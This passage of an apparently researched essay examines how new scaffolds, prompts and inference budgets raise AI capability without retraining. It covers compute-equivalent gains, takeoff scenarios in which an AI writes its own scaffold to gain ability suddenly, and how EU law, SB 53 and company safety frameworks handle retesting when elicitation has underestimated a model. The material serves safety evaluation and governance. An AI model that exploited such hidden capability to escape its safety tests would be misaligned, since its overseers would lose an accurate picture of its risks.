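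Even so, the gains on the hardest questions of this type were small. The model solved 70.7% of them at least once in 128 attempts with the original scaffold, and 70.7% and 73.2% with the two optimized ones. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, solved 78.0% with the original scaffold, so the extra training and size helped more than the new scaffolds did.

### Translating a jump into training compute

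A backdating test shows when an ability became available, but not how a 35-point gain compares with the progress that developers make by training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve a score as much as a given technique does. They calculate it in four steps:

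1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would reach the improved score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

(In these steps, C stands for compute, not for weights capability.)

For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved PaLM 62B on grade-school math by more than moving to PaLM 540B did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 540/62, or 9, times as much compute. Prompting therefore improved the smaller model by at least as much as a 9-fold increase in training compute would have. This also suggests that Wei and colleagues' threshold of about 100 billion parameters is only approximate, since the 62B model clearly benefited.

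Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for many techniques, using results that other researchers had published:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | About 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
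| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, math and dates | About the same |
| Training a checker to choose among 100 solutions | More than 26 on a math test | About 200 times |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Some, such as Toolformer, rely on fine-tuning and so produce new weights, not just a new scaffold. Where the cost per answer is high, part of the gain may come from the larger inference budget.

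In the invented case, suppose Model 2 took ten times as much training compute as Model 1, and that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the January scaffold, ten times the compute adds 25 points. Model 1's 35-point gain in July is therefore equivalent to multiplying its training compute by 10^(35/25), or about 25.

The other definition measures how much compute the July scaffold saves. With that scaffold, ten times the compute adds only 20 points, so a developer could reach January's 20% with 10^(35/20), or about 56, times less compute. Davidson and colleagues point out that both definitions are reasonable and that they give different results whenever a technique helps models of different sizes by different amounts.

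Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) was growing about 16-fold a year. At that rate, the factors of 25 and 56 correspond to 14 and 17 months of progress, respectively. Someone who takes the system view can say that more than a year of progress arrived in one day in July, while someone who takes the weights view can say that January's test underestimated the model by the same amount.

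The unit has serious limits, most of which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. PaLM 540B had too little training data for its size, so the comparison above overstates the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The gains they found with newer models were smaller. A huge gain can also mean that training compute hardly improves a particular score. A straight-line estimate for one combination of techniques on a math benchmark came out at 1.2 million. The unit also can't measure most work by agents, because a model that can't attempt a task without a scaffold has no starting score to compare. Comparing two scaffolds avoids that problem, but the result then depends on which one is the baseline.

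### Whether scaffolds had improved coding agents at all

A large stock of latent ability is often called an overhang. The size of the current overhang matters a great deal for forecasts, and the evidence on it is mixed.

In an early test, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found little gain from better scaffolding. It ran successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and fixing servers. In a basic scaffold, OpenAI's training after the initial text-prediction stage had raised the score from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the tools, prompts and selection among possible actions, which raised the score only to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

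In May 2025 Greenblatt wrote that scaffolding had so far brought "extremely minimal gains" on general-purpose autonomous software engineering. A reader objected that scaffolds had begun to matter for general problem-solving, and gave the example of Perplexity, a search company that had built a research tool in only about two weeks. The tool came fairly close to OpenAI's on a very hard set of expert questions, and the short build time suggested that Perplexity had done little training. Greenblatt replied that he meant only general software engineering, and that people had done better in narrower areas.

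The narrow claim is easier to defend, but some leaderboard scores from the time raise doubts about it. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless. Agentless follows a fixed procedure for repairing bugs, so Greenblatt could fairly call it specialized. But OpenHands, a general coding agent, scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Greenblatt could reply that bug repair is only one part of software engineering, and that any scaffold would look good compared with a minimal one.

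*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that current models can do much more than people have yet got them to do. One commenter doubted that better scaffolds would reveal much more capability on benchmarks like SWE-bench, noting that companies advertise such scores when they release a model, but the makers of coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor do not advertise scores for the tools. This is weak evidence, since those companies may care more about how pleasant a tool is to use.

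METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) gave the skeptics firmer support. A model's time horizon is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR resampled its data to see how often a commercial scaffold would beat one of METR's default scaffolds. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, which rates several possible actions before each step, in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit barely changed its result.

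By March, Greenblatt had changed his mind about very large projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes his experiments with a scaffold that manages many agents on software engineering (SWE) projects. The agents write tests and then keep improving the program until it does well on them. In two projects, he judged that they had done work that would take a person 3 to 12 months. He now thought the overhang on such projects was larger than he had believed, and that basic scaffolds were not enough to reveal it.

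Models' time horizons seemed to be about 20 times longer on easily checked projects than on METR's tasks, and he attributed most of the difference to the kind of task rather than to poor scaffolds at METR. He thought scaffolding matters most when a job would fill at least a third of the model's context window. A reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that the time horizons are also long because these projects are easy to split up and delegate.

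Greenblatt's experiments were not crossed, and he did not report running his scaffold on much older models. But Hu and colleagues' results from September fit his change of mind. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while most of the older models they tried on a sample showed no reliable gain. The claim of minimal gains was probably close to right for large, open-ended jobs in May 2025, because models then couldn't make good use of elaborate scaffolds, but it is no longer right. Large gains are also possible outside programming, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply when its scaffold began to preserve more of its earlier work.

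### Three predictions about takeoff

Whether capability can jump is central to an older dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky predicted that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. He argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and that a single insight can make a whole class of problems solvable.

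Hanson also thought that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in weeks or months, but he doubted that this growth would be local. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), he found it hard to accept that within a few weeks one small project could go from being weaker than a person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world. He expected progress to come from many modest improvements, which firms would copy, buy and sell.

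Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more measurable prediction in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also considered the idea that an AI might have enough raw power but lack one last insight, and suddenly be able to use all of that power once it had that insight. This is very close to the weights view of July. Christiano knew of no really good historical examples. He thought the first version of an important insight usually comes early or works badly, and people then spend a long time improving it.

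None of the three predicted benchmark scores in different scaffolds, so applying their views to the invented timeline takes some interpretation:

| | A hit on the system line | A hit on the weights line |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One project pulls far ahead in a very short time, whether through training or a scaffold | One project's new weights are far ahead of all others, even with every model in its best scaffold |
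| Hanson | Gains come from many sources and spread quickly to rivals | Rivals' weights stay fairly close together |
| Christiano | Weaker scaffolds bring smaller gains before the big one | Scores rise steadily as training compute grows |

On the system line, one idea added 35 points overnight in July, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's view. The gain would also fit Hanson's view if the scaffold, which the engineer published, helps every company's models. The scaffolds that carried over to other models in *MemoHarness* and *Harness^2* are modest evidence for Hanson, while a scaffold that worked only with its owner's weights would favor Yudkowsky. If earlier scaffolds had reached 28%, 37% and 46% in the spring, Christiano could say that the July gain was the end of a gradual climb that the table leaves out.

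The only step in the weights line is in September, when ten times the training compute brought 20 points, which fits Christiano's view. But the line is flat in July only because it counts 35 points of ability that nobody could use in January as already belonging to Model 1. A hidden reserve like this could make a sudden takeoff easier, because an AI that could write the July scaffold for itself might gain all 35 points in an afternoon, without a training run.

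Christiano's prediction is about economic output, Hanson's is about competition between projects, and Yudkowsky's is about what an AI can do to the world. All three depend on systems that actually run, so the system line is the right one for scoring them. The weights line is more useful for estimating how far the system line could rise before anyone trains another model.

Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded one forecast on which they disagreed, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. Google DeepMind reached an officially graded gold-medal score in July 2025, which is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's picture. Their terms required someone to have built the AI before that year's contest. If a developer had finished the weights in June and the scaffold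 in August, the AI would have existed in time under the weights view but not under the system view.

The choice of unit can also change whether progress seems to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Those models do by default much of what earlier models did only when told to think step by step. A trend line for the weights that gave earlier models full credit for their prompted scores would probably start higher and show less acceleration. Yet Greenblatt noted in 2025 that time horizons had grown surprisingly smoothly even as the main source of progress shifted toward reasoning. That supports Christiano's general expectation, since separate jumps can add up to a smooth trend.

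### Explaining away and counting late

A critic can object that the weights view can't be proved wrong, because whatever a new scaffold achieves, a defender can answer that the weights could do it all along. This is a fair complaint about anyone who makes the claim only after July. To avoid it, a defender has to make a prediction in January that could fail, such as that no admissible scaffold will take Model 1 above 40% at a stated budget before the end of the year. The July result would prove that prediction wrong. A defender who thinks the ability is several years old takes a further risk, because they also have to expect gains on weights of that age.

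Even then, the weights view only reclassifies the jump as a measurement error. If capability did not rise by 35 points in July, the January measurement was too low by at least 35 points, and a defender of the view needs to explain how large the next error might be. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to estimate such future gains for existing models, using the compute-equivalent gain. They say their first attempt involves a lot of guesswork.

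The system view faces the opposite objection, that it counts overdue discoveries as progress. If a competent engineer could have written the July scaffold in January, the 35 points partly reflect how long it took for someone to try. Defenders can reply that late discoveries are normal in the history of technology. Bayer had been selling aspirin since 1899 when trials in the 1970s and 1980s showed that it helps prevent heart attacks. The pill hadn't changed, but doctors could now use it for that purpose, and it would be odd to say that medicine hadn't advanced.

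That reply is adequate as a description of the past, but a forecaster can't use it to judge whether to expect another 35 points next July. The best available guide is the backdating test. If old and new weights gain equally, the scaffold has probably used up part of a backlog, and the gain may not repeat. Davidson and colleagues suspect that this is true of majority voting, since there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. If only recent weights gain, each new model may make further scaffolds worth inventing. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often benefit more from such techniques, and Hu and colleagues' results on ProgramBench suggest that this is still true of the largest programming tasks. In bug repair, where newer models gain less and less from a fuller scaffold, forecasters should expect fewer gains like July's.

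## Which unit safety tests and regulations use

Safety rules have to specify in advance what a developer must test and when it must retest. Suppose the tasks in the invented case measure a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half of them. In January the model solved 20%, so the developer released it without those safeguards. In July an outside engineer's scaffold raised the score to 55% with the same weights. Who then has to act, if anyone, depends on whether the rule applies to weights, systems or companies.

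### Models and systems in European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Duties for systems depend mainly on their use and are heaviest for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Duties for general-purpose models fall on the company that provides the model and are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

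Companies can show they comply with the model rules by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models or order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

The Code's rules on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to models "and not AI systems". But companies must also consider what they can reasonably foresee about the software others may build around a model and the computing power available when it runs. The glossary treats the same model with different tools as different versions. In the notation P(w, s, b), the Code regulates w but requires companies to examine plausible values of s and b.

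For its main tests, the Code says a company must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and inference budget, or by fine-tuning. The elicitation must at least match what likely misusers could achieve and the scaffolds the company expects people to use. That includes scaffolds already used with similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests, with enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

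In practice, these minimums mean that S should consist of the scaffolds that a relevant attacker or an ordinary customer could plausibly use. A hacker can install a public program that scans for security flaws, so a test of hacking should include one, even if the scanner's developers deserve much of the credit for the result. Excluding scaffolds that supply part of the solution makes sense for comparing models, but it would make a safety test too lenient.

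California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any further training that the developer applied to an earlier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Inference doesn't count, so a model trained with less compute stays outside the definition no matter how long it runs on each question.

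Frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and use it to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law doesn't prescribe an elicitation method.

The chess-engine problem also arises in SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". To apply this exclusion, a court might need something like the test of swapping in a much weaker model to see whether the harm would still have happened.

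### What makes a company test again

Much of the detail in both places depends on frameworks that companies write for themselves. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Early frameworks had fairly mechanical triggers for retesting. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure progress in elicitation directly. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

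Anthropic had difficulty following such a schedule. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round of tests in the first year finished three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several attempts. Tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer mentioned in the policy, and Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. It judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low. It also extended the time between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing elicitation.

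Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models, including old ones. Between reports, it analyzes any newly released model that it judges significantly more capable than those already analyzed. It also analyzes a model in internal use within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A better outside scaffold for an old model doesn't trigger either analysis, so Anthropic normally wouldn't assess its effect until the next scheduled report.

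OpenAI's triggers depend more on what the company deploys. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests during development and before deployment. The framework covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available at the time and treats the result as a lower bound. One of the framework's most serious thresholds describes a system, a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In May 2026, when it published a separate document for legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach.

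Google DeepMind's 2025 framework replaced the fixed compute intervals with regular tests and an alert threshold below the level the company considers dangerous. The threshold is meant to be low enough that a model still under it won't reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. It also gives models scaffolding in these tests, so the results reflect the systems people are likely to build.

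Even with a good schedule, companies and reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

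### How evaluators choose a scaffold and a budget

Under METR's published guidelines on elicitation, evaluators first adapt a scaffold on practice tasks, giving the model suitable tools and removing needless obstacles such as refusals or badly formatted commands. They then run the finished agent on different tasks, because a scaffold fitted to the test tasks would inflate the score. Next they read the failures and separate those that a little more engineering would probably fix from those that show a real limit. The final estimate allows for the fixable failures and includes a margin for improvements that others may find later.

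The inference budget matters less if scores have stopped rising by the time the agent reaches it, as they nearly had in METR's test of Claude Code. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found no such plateau in a 2026 study of hacking. Seven models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 steps.

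On a task like this, the score depends partly on the evaluator's budget, and an attacker needs only money to exceed that budget. Reporting scores at several budgets helps readers extrapolate to an attacker with a larger one. But a curve measured with one scaffold doesn't show how a better scaffold would score at the same budget.

Developers have reported using some of these methods in their own tests. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares eight developers' models, lists flexible token limits in hacking tests. It also lists some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

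### When a scaffold takes a released model over the threshold

Careful elicitation in January might have uncovered the July scaffold, but nobody could guarantee it. Once the engineer publishes it, the developer's duties depend on which rules apply:

| Rule | Does the outside scaffold trigger anything? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, once the developer has reason to think its safety case no longer holds | Update its report; if the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary |
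| SB 53 | Not by itself | Follow its own framework, and report any critical safety incident |
| Anthropic's policy | Not by itself | Cover the model in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's framework | Not clearly, unless OpenAI changes its own deployment | Retest before a significant change in deployment |

The Code requires an update whichever view of capability a company takes. On the system view, the model's capabilities changed in July, and the Code lists access to additional tools and more inference compute as examples of such a change. On the weights view, the capabilities stayed the same but January's test was wrong, and the Code also requires an update when new developments suggest that an assessment was materially inaccurate.

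Whether capability belongs to the weights or the whole system could still matter for routine updates. The Code requires a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, unless their capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have stayed the same. A company might argue that a model's capabilities stay the same as long as its weights do, though the Code's examples count against that reading.

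The deadline for updating the report depends on who built the scaffold. If an outsider publishes one, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums, among other methods, to find such problems. If the developer adds the scaffold to its own product and the change calls for an updated report, it must finish the report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

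SB 53 requires much less. The developer hasn't deployed a modified model, so it doesn't have to issue a new report. The law bars it from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could prevent it from citing January's result as if it were still current. If someone uses the scaffold to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law does not make developers liable for what others do downstream, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out.

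The engineer has almost no duties under any of these rules. SB 53 applies to people who train frontier models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute. The AI Act's system rules could apply if the engineer sold the scaffold as part of a product for a high-risk use, but the list of such uses has no general entry for hacking tools.

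A developer can add a filter to a model or stop offering it within days if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but it can't recall copies of the weights that people have downloaded.

### Choosing among the remedies

Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that once a model is released, many more people can raise its capabilities than could have trained it. They cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% of the original training, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000, and a scaffold may need no training. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at capability levels below those that currently seem dangerous.

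The buffer might have to be very large. In the invented case, the model scored 20% against a threshold of 50%, so only a buffer of at least 30 points would have triggered the safeguards in January. Ten times the training compute adds 25 points in the January scaffold, so a 30-point buffer corresponds to about 16 times the compute. A sixfold buffer would have covered only 19 points. A 30-point buffer would also require extra safeguards for every model that scores 20% or more, including those that no later scaffold will improve much.

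The Code requires a safety margin but does not fix its size. It sensibly suggests basing the margin on how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Running new scaffolds on old weights would measure that accuracy. If later scaffolds had typically raised the scores of already assessed models by 10 points in a year, and by 30 in the worst case, a company could use those figures to set its margin.

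Scheduled retesting shortens the period the margin has to cover. If important scaffolds appear at random times, testing every six months catches them three months late on average, and testing every three months about six weeks late. More frequent testing means retesting old models more often and may make the tests worse, as Anthropic concluded when it lengthened its interval.

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose relying less on the model for safety, because whether an output is harmful often depends on context the model cannot see. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a scam, depending on the link the sender adds. They would put more defenses, such as email filters, where attacks happen, and use tests of models mainly to learn what attackers may soon be able to do.

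Davidson and colleagues could agree that testing the bare model doesn't establish safety, but they conclude that developers should be more cautious before release. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on context, but this doesn't show that capability does too, since weights that can write the email can write it for either sender. Their approach works well against scams, because filters get many chances to stop them and society can survive some failures. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic and access to the model may be one of the few things anyone can control.

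In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if performance depends increasingly on computing power at the time of use, thresholds based on training compute, like those in the AI Act and SB 53, become a worse guide to danger. But high running costs would also limit how many copies of the strongest systems anyone can operate, and make stolen or downloaded weights less useful to people who can't pay to run them.

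Ord's point qualifies the warning from Davidson and colleagues, because a scaffold that is free to copy may still be expensive to run. If an attack with the July scaffold costs $2, the developer should assume that almost anyone can attempt it. If it costs $20,000, well-funded groups are the immediate concern. The higher price offers only temporary protection, because at the tenfold yearly fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the same attack would cost $2 after four years.

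Rules on deployed systems can require testing with the scaffold and budget that people really use. They suit products with a known seller and purpose, but they can't cover an attacker who assembles a scaffold in private. Rules on developers apply to a few companies that regulators can identify, and those companies may run their most powerful systems internally before anyone else has access. SB 53 partly covers this internal use by requiring large developers to assess its catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

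A workable policy probably needs several of these remedies, and METR (2025) has published a sample framework that combines safety margins, state-of-the-art elicitation and trigger points for new tests. The right balance depends on whether the developer can still act after release. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, frequent retesting with the best current scaffolds can justify a smaller margin. If the weights can be downloaded, the developer can only warn people about what retesting finds, so the margin before release has to allow for years of better scaffolds and cheaper inference.
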